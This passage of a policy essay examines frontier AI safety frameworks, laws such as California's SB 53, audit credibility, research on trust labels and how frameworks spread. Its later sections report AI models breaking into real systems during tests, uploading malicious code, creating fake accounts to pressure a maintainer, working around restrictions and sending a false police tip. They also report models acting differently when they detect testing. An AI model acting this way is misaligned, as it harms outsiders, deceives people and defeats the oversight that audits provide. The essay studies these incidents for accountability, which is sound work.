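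There isn't much evidence yet that the laws have made frameworks vaguer. Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the law was the cause. Google DeepMind and xAI had already made some of their wording less precise in 2025, before any of these laws was in force, so companies clearly have other reasons for doing so. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, a law that makes companies keep even modest promises is better than one that locks in the wrong test.

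Legislators have several ways to limit the problem.

**Minimum contents.** SB 53 requires frameworks to cover ten subjects, so a company can't leave out, say, internal use, but it can still answer vaguely. The EU code is stricter on this point because it generally requires companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. A company could still choose a poor measure, but the AI Office would have something specific to question.

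A regulator could specify how much detail a framework needs. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts of the bill let the attorney general update its definitions by regulation, but the final version leaves the Department of Technology to make recommendations to the legislature. Because the penalties apply to a company that fails to publish a "compliant document", the attorney general could still argue that a framework with only a sentence about thresholds doesn't really describe how the company sets them. Even informal guidance on what the office would accept could discourage the vaguest drafting.

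An auditor in Illinois can compare a company's conduct with its framework, but that doesn't make a vague framework clearer. If the auditor also had to publish the list of uncheckable commitments that Homewood and colleagues suggest, a vague framework would at least cause the company some embarrassment.

**Penalties for false statements.** SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a company manages it, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. The ban on misleading claims about risk management seems broad enough to cover statements about a voluntary policy, which would reduce the advantage of keeping two documents. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The rule deters lying, but it may also encourage companies to be slightly vaguer, because it is hard to prove that a vague statement is false.

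*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report by 13 writers from the think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53's basic approach, in which companies design their own risk management because they have most of the expertise, and the government checks their claims. The report treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape the law for years, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports by urgency. It recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate and assess AI, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

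The Hugging Face case supports the recommendation about incidents. But "verify" overstates what SB 53 now allows. The state receives summaries and incident reports, and the Act gives it no power to inspect a model or require an outside audit. METR needed more than such documents to assess one section of an Anthropic report.

California's government has since proposed going further. After the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Under the resulting recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety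 framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

State standards would address the vagueness problem, because a company couldn't escape a requirement by leaving it out of its framework. The state would also have to choose tests and thresholds that experts still disagree about. AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December, would adopt many of the recommendations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill and summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, real enforcement and a training threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. California bills usually take effect the following January, so a version passed in 2027 would probably apply from 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators voted to speed it up.

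### Who reads the reports

California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI warned that governments might lack the resources to monitor incident reports, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

Expertise is probably a bigger difficulty for the agency than the amount of reading. If six large developers each sent a summary every three months, the agency would receive 24 a year, which a few people could read carefully. Those people would need to know enough to notice what was missing, for example that a company had tested a model without giving it the tools the company's own staff use. The agency has hired at least some relevant expertise, since someone who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* now works there. Another co-writer has moved to Anthropic and an adviser on the paper has moved to OpenAI, so the state is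 competing for such people with the companies it oversees.

Illinois has also given the job to its emergency agency, but the annual audits should provide some of the expertise the agency lacks. New York chose its financial regulator, which has experience supervising large companies and their auditors, but not testing AI models.

The AI Office is better equipped. Mätzler notes that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. It can also call on a panel of independent scientists. The office's question about models becoming harder to monitor suggests that someone there follows the research closely.

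Three European nonprofits and researchers including Stuart Russell argue in an open letter that the most demanding EU obligations still rely on companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results itself. The Commission has the legal power to run such tests but has not announced using it on OpenAI or Anthropic.

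### Federal proposals

Congress could replace much of the state system, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, and the House discussion draft from June covers independent verification. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements such as the September accord. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws. For now, state laws are the main source of enforceable duties for American developers at home, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks they already amount to a national standard in practice.

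## Whether openness makes a framework credible

Even if outsiders can verify that a company follows its safety framework, people's trust may not match the evidence. They can trust a company because of a reassuring logo, or distrust one that has opened its records to several auditors. In a 2013 TED talk, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that the aim should be more trust in the trustworthy but not in the untrustworthy, rather than simply more trust. Whether a company is trustworthy depends on its competence, honesty and reliability, not on people's attitude towards it. A framework is credible when evidence of those qualities justifies people's trust in it.

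Psychologists further distinguish between actual trustworthiness, perceived trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour (*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI*, 2025). For example, a bank's managers might overrate a developer's safety work but still refuse to use its models because a failure would cost too much. Researchers can measure perceptions with a questionnaire and behaviour with a simulated purchase, but they also need to know what the company actually does to find out whether the trust is warranted.

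### Whose trust is at stake

A regulator such as the EU's AI Office can demand records if it doesn't trust a developer. An insurer loses money if it underestimates how likely a developer is to cause an expensive accident. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require explicit insurance for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers, which would give insurers a strong reason to ask for audits. Business customers can put safety questions into their contracts. Rival firms have the expertise to recognize a weak safety case, but they also gain from a competitor's embarrassment. Members of the public mostly see headlines and logos, and researchers have studied the public far more than the other groups.

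For AI that companies sell as an online service, *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) distinguishes trust in the technology from trust in the provider. A safety framework mainly concerns the provider's conduct, but most experiments measure how much people trust a particular AI system, so their results may not apply to safety frameworks.

### What a passed audit is worth

Take 1,000 imaginary developers, of which 700 follow their frameworks. Someone who knows nothing else about a developer should be 70% confident that it complies. An auditor then examines all 1,000 and passes 95% of the compliant ones, which is 665. If the auditor also passes 30% of the 300 non-compliant developers, 90 of them get a pass they don't deserve. The probability that a developer with a pass complies is:

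$$\frac{665}{665 + 90} \approx 0.88$$

A more lenient auditor, who passes 80% of the non-compliant developers, hands out 240 undeserved passes:

$$\frac{665}{665 + 240} \approx 0.73$$

| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes among compliant developers | 95% | 95% |
| Passes among non-compliant developers | 30% | 80% |
| Confidence after a pass | 88% | 73% |
| Confidence after a fail | 14% | 37% |

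A compliant developer is about 3.2 times as likely as a non-compliant one to pass the strict audit, but only 1.2 times as likely to pass the lenient one. If compliant and non-compliant developers were equally likely to pass an audit, its result would not help outsiders tell them apart.

Publicity doesn't change these ratios. However widely a company advertises a lenient audit, a pass should raise readers' confidence by only about three percentage points. But readers can't work that out unless they know how the auditor operates. A reader who thinks the two kinds of auditor equally likely should be about 80% confident after a pass. If the auditor then published its methods and the access it had, the reader could move up to 88% if the auditor was strict, or down to 73% if it was lenient. Openness would improve the reader's judgment in both cases, but it would help the company only if the auditor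 was strict.

Readers also need to know about audits the company did not disclose. Suppose it hires two strict auditors and publishes a pass from either one. If the auditors make their mistakes independently, a non-compliant company now has a 51% chance of at least one pass, and a published pass justifies only 82% confidence. Readers who don't know about the other auditor will still think it justifies 88%.

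Nobody has measured these rates for AI auditors, but there is reason to fear that undeserved passes are common. In August 2026, Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on the identity a tester presents. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work at AI labs. The effects were small on average. But newer models no longer mention in their reasoning whom they are talking to, as older ones sometimes did, so an auditor may not notice that a model is answering more cautiously than usual.

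### Labels on imaginary products

People can respond strongly to a certificate with no audit behind it. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants saw an invented "trustworthy AI" label on fictional systems. The first experiment asked 128 people, mostly in Germany, to imagine applying for a job at a company that screened applications with a system called MyJob. Those who saw the label and an explanation of it rated MyJob's competence almost one point higher on a seven-point scale than those who didn't, and their intention to use it 1.1 points higher. In the second experiment, with 232 people, a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI worked better than a plain one.

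The third experiment had 846 participants, recruited to represent the UK population. The label again raised trust, by similar amounts for high-stakes uses such as hiring and low-stakes ones such as music recommendations. Seeing a labelled system also made people trust an unlabelled one less.

De Almeida and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so their experiments are good evidence that a label can cause trust. The researchers' word that experts had checked the system was enough for participants to trust it more. There was no audit to disclose, so the experiments are not evidence that openness causes trust.

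In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people about hypothetical uses of AI, with and without the Swiss Digital Trust Label. This is a real label that requires an audit against 35 criteria. The label raised trust in the systems and willingness to use them, particularly for medical diagnosis, hiring and loans. Because each participant judged systems both with and without the label, they may have guessed the purpose of the study. In 12 separate interviews, people strongly preferred independent audits and doubted that a label could resolve their worries about how well a system performs.

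Other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally didn't change people's trust in an AI system, except among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted systems with a seal for formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified), although they understood that seal least.

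In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested whether a mathematical proof that an AI financial adviser works correctly would persuade people. They asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest. Each of four groups had a different adviser: a human, an AI system with no quality check, an AI system certified by TÜV (a German inspection agency best known for checking cars), or an AI system that mathematicians had proved to work correctly.

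Average trust in the three AI advisers was almost the same, at 3.16 out of 5 for the unchecked one and 3.06 and 3.04 for the other two. People invested more with the mathematically proven adviser than with the unchecked one (about €56,000 against €52,000), but the difference could easily be due to chance. They also felt they understood the proven adviser better. Learning how the investment had turned out did change their trust substantially. Half of them saw a gain of 10% a year and the rest a loss of 3% a year.

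Once people have used a system, its performance may also matter more to them than its certificates. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of an experiment with 644 people, reports that certification at first raised trust and made users less vigilant, but that these effects faded after users had worked with the AI. Judging a system by experience is sensible when it often makes visible mistakes. It works badly for the risks a safety framework addresses, because a developer with poor safeguards could go for years without a catastrophe and look as reliable as a careful one.

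Wording can also affect how people see a technology. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines that described AI in cars with one of those two words. "Trustworthy" made the technology seem more benevolent and easier to use, but didn't significantly change how people judged specific situations.

### When the information is true

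An experiment with truthful disclosures comes closer to testing openness. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of ten AI systems, some of them "lemons" that performed badly. Participants did three tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, for ten rounds each. In every round they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of the systems. A system's quality depended on its accuracy and on how good its data were. Some participants saw neither score, some saw only accuracy, and one group, in a market with a high share of lemons, saw both.

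People who saw no scores used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Accuracy scores helped people avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in their number, but didn't lead people to delegate more often. Those who saw both scores could identify systems that were right 90% of the time, yet delegated only about 58% of their decisions to them. They earned about 20% less than if they had always delegated.

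Partial disclosure therefore helped people place their trust more accurately without increasing how much they used AI, which is close to what O'Neill recommends. It also suggests that even a company that deserves trust shouldn't expect openness to win everyone over. But participants could trust the scores because researchers supplied them, and accuracy is much easier to express as a number than the quality of a company's safety decisions. None of these experiments tested a safety framework or studied regulators or insurers.

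### Two scorecards for disclosure

Researchers have also scored real developers on what they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an annual index, rates 13 companies on 100 indicators, including ones on training data, computing power, risk tests and use of the models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

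Scores probably fell partly because the researchers made the test harder by changing many of the indicators, and because they added new companies. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index did considerably better, so scores also depend on effort.

The index measures disclosure, not safety or trust. IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean that its models are the safest or that everything it published is true. O'Neill warned in her 2002 Reith Lectures that transparency may end secrecy without limiting deception. Companies often publish the results of risk tests with too little detail for anyone to repeat them, and none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Readers therefore can't tell how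 far to trust those results, just as they couldn't tell how far to trust an audit without knowing which kind of auditor the company hired.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Openness may have helped them win customers, but it is equally possible that their customers demanded the documents. AI gained more than a billion users while most developers disclosed little, so consumers evidently don't need much openness before they use a product, although they may use it without trusting its maker. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

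The second scorecard assesses whether 16 companies kept the eight voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, which included testing models for dangers and protecting model weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company scored one on an indicator if the evidence was sufficient, and zero otherwise.

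The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. On protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. However, a company with excellent secret defences would get the same zero as one with none. Some of the 11 also do little model development, so they had few weights to protect.

Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a zero on the others usually doesn't show that a company broke the commitment. But it does mean that two years after the company publicly made the commitment, outsiders had little more reason to believe it had been kept than on the day of the signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done for each commitment, for instance six months after making it. They didn't measure whether anyone trusted higher-scoring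 companies more.

### Anthropic's bad news

Companies can easily be open about good results, but Anthropic has also disclosed bad ones. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, it reported four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.

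The unflattering parts of this account are the most believable, because a company that only wanted to look good probably wouldn't call its own models reckless. The finding about concealment reflects better on Anthropic, and outsiders would need the transcripts to confirm it.

In a separate incident in July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. Its report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), found that when researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often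 stated that they were being tested, which makes it hard to know how they would behave outside a test.

In its own assessment of this incident, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Someone who had read only about the company's four cases would know that Claude could be reckless, but not that it had tried to deceive a stranger, so the institute's report added something important. But the institute had its own stake in the account, because it had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Each organisation had reasons to emphasise the other's part in what went wrong, so readers are better off with both reports.

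On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Usually, it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

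In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The police objected to the delay, not the disclosure. The two-month delay could reflect slow detection or slow reporting, which would damage Anthropic's credibility in different ways. If Anthropic took most of that time to notice the tip, its monitoring was poor, but if it noticed quickly and then waited, it was less candid than the eventual disclosure suggests. Publishing the date of discovery for every incident would let outsiders tell which it was. A legal deadline like California's, which runs from discovery, wouldn't help with slow detection.

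### Is candour punished?

Anthropic could have avoided the complaint from Philadelphia by saying nothing, since the police might never have learned where the tip came from. Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures also prompted questions from the EU's AI Office. A developer that monitors its models closely and reports what it finds can seem more dangerous than one that doesn't monitor them.

Experiments suggest that admitting an AI system's flaws lowers ordinary users' trust only slightly. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a study of 2,610 people who used an AI system that tended to flatter them or agree too readily. Warning them about this lowered their trust in the system's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and in its performance by 0.11, both small effects. People also said they were slightly less likely to return, but the warnings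 did little to reduce the influence of the AI's advice.

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people who disclose their use of AI lose others' trust, whether the disclosure is voluntary or compulsory. Disclosing AI use differs from reporting a failure of one's own safeguards, and the paper does not compare companies that report such failures with companies that hide them and get caught.

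Economic theory predicts that all but the worst companies will eventually disclose how good they are, provided disclosure is free and anyone can verify it. The best company discloses first, the second-best follows to avoid seeming average, and so on down the line. Erlei and colleagues review evidence that this often doesn't happen in practice, because sellers disclose selectively, delay bad news or make it hard to understand. Disclosure is particularly likely to fail with safety incidents, since outsiders who hear nothing can't tell whether there was anything to report.

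Outsiders are less likely to misread silence when disclosure is compulsory. Erlei and colleagues cite a case in which prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and customers to prefer cleaner restaurants. Public ratings of healthcare providers also affected patients' choices, but they encouraged some providers to select which patients they treated. Similarly, an AI developer that had to publish how many incidents it had might run fewer tests that could reveal one.

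Independent reports can make up for a company's silence only if someone outside the company has the evidence. The UK institute could describe Claude's fake accounts because they appeared in its own test. The Philadelphia police had the tip but apparently did not know that an AI had sent it. If an incident leaves no trace outside the company, the public depends on an embedded assessor, an employee or the company itself to report it.

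Announcing an audit before it starts would help, because readers could then draw conclusions from a missing result. If a company that would certainly publish a pass announces an audit by a strict auditor, then publishes nothing after the audit ends, readers should treat the silence as a fail. In the earlier example, their confidence would drop from 70% to 14%.

### The charge of audit washing

Critics call it "audit washing" when an audit gives a company credibility it doesn't deserve. In the worked example, about 12 of every 100 developers that pass the strict audit are breaking their rules, compared with 27 of every 100 that pass the lenient one. A customer who mistakes a lenient audit for a strict one therefore takes more than twice the risk they think they are taking. The experiments by de Almeida and colleagues suggest that this mistake is plausible and that lenient audits could spread.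 If people distrust products without a label, an honest company that refuses a cheap label may lose customers to a company that buys one.

*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues that developers racing one another may be tempted to overstate how responsible they are, and that restricting outsiders' access makes this easier. Some critics think embedded assessors will add to the problem. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks start to see employees as friends.

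Critics also object to Anthropic's right to redact. Amodei has ruled out removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. This criticism is hard to dismiss because readers can't see whether a redacted passage would have helped a hacker or embarrassed the company. They have to rely on METR to tell them whether it mattered.

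The main reply is that the alternatives are worse. Brundage and colleagues argue that many safety details should stay confidential and require expertise to interpret, so publishing more documents can't replace audits. Without auditors, the public would have to rely on companies "grading their own homework". They accept that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" and, besides stating how much assurance each audit provides, propose two safeguards. Companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would fund public assessments of auditors' work. An "auditor of auditors" could also withdraw accreditation from bad auditors, on the model of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies.

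Stating an audit's assurance level helps regulators and insurers, who can interpret it and act on it. It helps consumers less, because they may see only the words "independently audited". Advertising rules could require a company to state the audit's scope and assurance level whenever it advertises that it passed, much as lenders have to state an interest rate.

Readers could also look at how often an auditor fails its clients, but with only six developers, it would take years to tell a strict auditor from a lenient one. In the worked example, the strict auditor fails 245 developers out of 1,000 and the lenient one fails 95. Among six developers, those rates average about 1.5 and 0.6 failures a round.

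A quicker sign is whether an auditor publishes criticism the company would not welcome. METR published doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold, and Apollo Research complained publicly about OpenAI's terms. An auditor could still be too gentle on other points, but it would be unlikely to publish such criticism if its only purpose were to make the company look good.

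## Whether openness leads other companies to adopt a framework

Anthropic hoped that other companies would draw on its safety framework when they wrote their own, and eleven have since published one. Whether openness caused this depends partly on what counts as adoption. A company can adopt a framework in three ways:

- **Copying:** it takes ideas or wording from another company's text.
- **Commitment:** it promises in public to follow certain rules.
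- **Changed practice:** it does something it would not otherwise have done, such as delaying a release until its safeguards work.

Copying a rival's framework, signing a pledge and trusting the rival don't always go together. A developer might copy a rival's tests into an internal manual without telling anyone, or sign a pledge that describes what it already does. A company can also copy a framework without trusting the rival that wrote it. Openness clearly helps with copying, because nobody can borrow from a text they can't read. Its effect on pledges and trust is much less certain.

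### From one framework to twelve

METR proposed these policies in 2023, and Anthropic published one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had detailed policies by the time of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). At the summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own frameworks, and four more signed later. The 2025 edition of METR's report reports twelve published frameworks as of December 2025. California now requires large developers to publish one, so the number may have grown since.

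The timing suggests that the Seoul promise mattered. Companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all did so that month, and xAI published a draft. If Anthropic's policy alone had persuaded them, their frameworks would probably have appeared at more scattered times. But having three examples to work from must have made the deadline easier to meet.

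Eight of the twenty signatories, including IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung, had no framework on METR's list. IBM ranked first in the 2025 transparency index, so a company can be unusually open about its models without having such a framework. IBM may think it doesn't need one because it doesn't build the most capable models.

### What the later frameworks kept

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind include all nine, but the companies that followed them include fewer.

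| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies that leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Some form of oversight | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| When or how often to test | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
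| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Of the nine later companies, only G42, Meta and Microsoft kept every element of the framework. Every company has a process for updating its policy, which requires little of it and leaves it free to change course. Fewer say when they would stop developing a model, or promise to test it thoroughly enough to find out what it can do, because those commitments could force them to give up a product.

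The companies also chose different dangers to cover. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover chemical or biological weapons, but only six specifically list AI that automates AI research. Cohere's covers neither and instead deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code.

Some of the wording is similar enough to suggest borrowing. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds". Anthropic's threshold for weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and one of Microsoft's refers to a "medium-skilled actor" with a similar education. However, the companies could have got these ideas from a shared adviser. METR's *Published company policies* includes example drafts, one of them for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, and offers help to companies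 considering a policy. METR therefore has some stake in whether companies adopt such policies, although it describes its drafts as illustrative and doesn't endorse the policies it lists.

METR's table records whether a framework includes an element, not how good that element is. All twelve frameworks mention oversight, for example, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of them zero for internal audit. Eight got zero on the criterion of having a dedicated risk executive, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail.

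Companies had most to gain from copying one another on governance. A company that took the best governance practice from each framework would score 75%, but the median score is 20%. The equivalent figures for analysing risk are 39% and 17%. Governance ought to be easier to copy, since banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. Anyone can read how Anthropic defines its risk officer's role, but most of its competitors still haven't created an equivalent. This is fairly good evidence that lack of information isn't what stops them.

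### Other reasons to adopt

Legal duty can't fully explain why frameworks spread, because all twelve companies published theirs before California's law took effect in January 2026. They may have expected legal requirements, though. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 that summer, before Newsom vetoed it.

Published frameworks may also have influenced the law. The EU code requires companies to define levels of risk by what a model can do, much as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did. California's statute refers to thresholds that may have multiple tiers. Legislators could hardly have built on these ideas if the companies had kept them private. Openness may therefore spread a framework more effectively by informing legislation than by prompting competitors to copy it, because a law also applies to companies that would never have adopted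 a framework voluntarily.

Governments can press companies to adopt a framework whether or not it is public. The British and South Korean governments organised the Seoul commitments in public, but the companies at the White House in August 2026 accepted a testing framework that the public still can't read, as Nolan reported. That secrecy did make it harder for smaller developers to join.

There is less evidence about customers and insurers. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, and its framework concentrates on problems that would worry them, such as insecure code, so customer demand may have shaped it. But such demand won't necessarily produce rules about catastrophes, because most of the victims would not be customers. Insurers have a more direct interest in large losses, but nobody has shown that they caused any of the twelve companies to publish a framework.

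A company may adopt a framework because it doesn't want to be the only leading developer without one, or decide against one because it doesn't want to be the only developer that delays a release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses the second concern by allowing the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

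### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

The EU's code of practice is a useful test because anyone can read it for free. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025, but no major Chinese developer was. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the code's copyright requirements. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

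Meta read the rules and rejected them, so openness gave it an informed reason to stay out. A company has more to object to in a detailed text it expects to be held to than in a vague pledge.

Fourteen months later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, initiated the White House accord. In *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Stan (2026) relays reports that he got the idea from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. He circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support before the executives had lunch with Trump. The accord is one page long and has no penalties. Trump posted the text that night, after the companies had agreed to it, so its publication can't be why they signed. Publication doesn't seem to have attracted other companies since, either. According to Stan, only the same six accepted deadlines in December.

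It is also unclear how much the signatories changed. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures in some form or had previously promised them.

Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch, but neither company signed, and neither appears to have publicly explained why. The missing signatures are poor evidence that the companies oppose outside checks, since both have published frameworks and signed the EU code. Microsoft had also agreed in May to let the Commerce Department test its models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

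Microsoft may have wanted something stricter or clearer. *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Smith, the company's president, described Washington's approach in July as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. But Smith made his remark before the accord existed, and the December paper came out after the signing, so neither establishes a motive. A list of signatories shows which companies were willing to sign a specific text at the time, but it is weak evidence of how carefully the absent companies work.

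### What happened with ISO 14001

Researchers have had much longer to study ISO 14001, an environmental management standard first published in 1996. An organisation that follows it sets its own environmental targets, assigns responsibilities, keeps records and corrects failures. The standard sets no limits on pollution, so it resembles a law that makes AI developers follow frameworks they wrote themselves.

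ISO 14001 has spread to hundreds of thousands of organisations without being especially open. ISO sells the text. A company that wants a certificate pays an outside firm to audit it, and can show the certificate to customers without publishing the audit report.

Customers were a major reason for the spread. Ford and General Motors, for example, told their suppliers to get certified. In *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (2005), Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Ann Terlaak found that American factories were more likely to seek a certificate when their potential buyers were far away or foreign, and so less able to see how a factory was run. Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski found a similar pattern across 108 countries in *Racing to the Bottom?* (2006). Certificates were more common in countries whose main export markets had already adopted the standard.

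The evidence on performance is encouraging but mixed. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash compared more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than the others, after accounting for each facility's past pollution and record of obeying the law. But facilities chose whether to apply, and managers who already planned to clean up may have been keener to apply. Statistical adjustments can't completely rule this out.

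A certificate also doesn't guarantee that anyone uses the system. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann showed in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011) that certified facilities varied in how seriously they applied the standard, and that those that applied it seriously had better environmental performance than those that did so superficially.

Outside audits may explain why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry launched after the 1984 Bhopal disaster. Its codes of conduct were public, but in its early years it had no independent audits and no real penalties. King and Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that Responsible Care members improved more slowly than chemical companies that hadn't joined. The two programmes differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect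 of auditing, but it suggests that a public promise is a weak incentive when nobody checks whether companies keep it.

Businesses that buy AI, like distant buyers of car parts, can't inspect the developer themselves. They could require an audit before buying. But there are only a few frontier models, so a software company would find it harder to replace one than Ford would to find another supplier of brake pads. AI customers may therefore have less power to insist on an audit.

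### Borrowed words, weak rules and audit bills

The case of the superficial ISO 14001 users supports a common objection to open frameworks, that a company can borrow the wording without doing the work. A developer could quickly copy Anthropic's thresholds without having anyone on staff who knows how to test for them. Publication makes this easier, and readers may not be able to tell the two documents apart.

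Hiding good frameworks would be a poor remedy, though, because careful companies would lose the examples too. SB 53 also requires a large developer to keep a precise commitment even if it copied the wording. An audit requirement like Illinois's would help expose companies that copied a procedure but never used it. For developers outside those laws, borrowed text is evidence only of copying.

Critics also worry that companies will converge on the weakest framework, because each can see how little its competitors promise. Stelling and colleagues warn that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. If one company releases a dangerous model, a second can argue that its own adds little risk, and a third can then point to both. Anthropic's narrower promise to delay depends partly on what its competitors are doing, which shows that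 even the highest-scoring company takes this pressure seriously.

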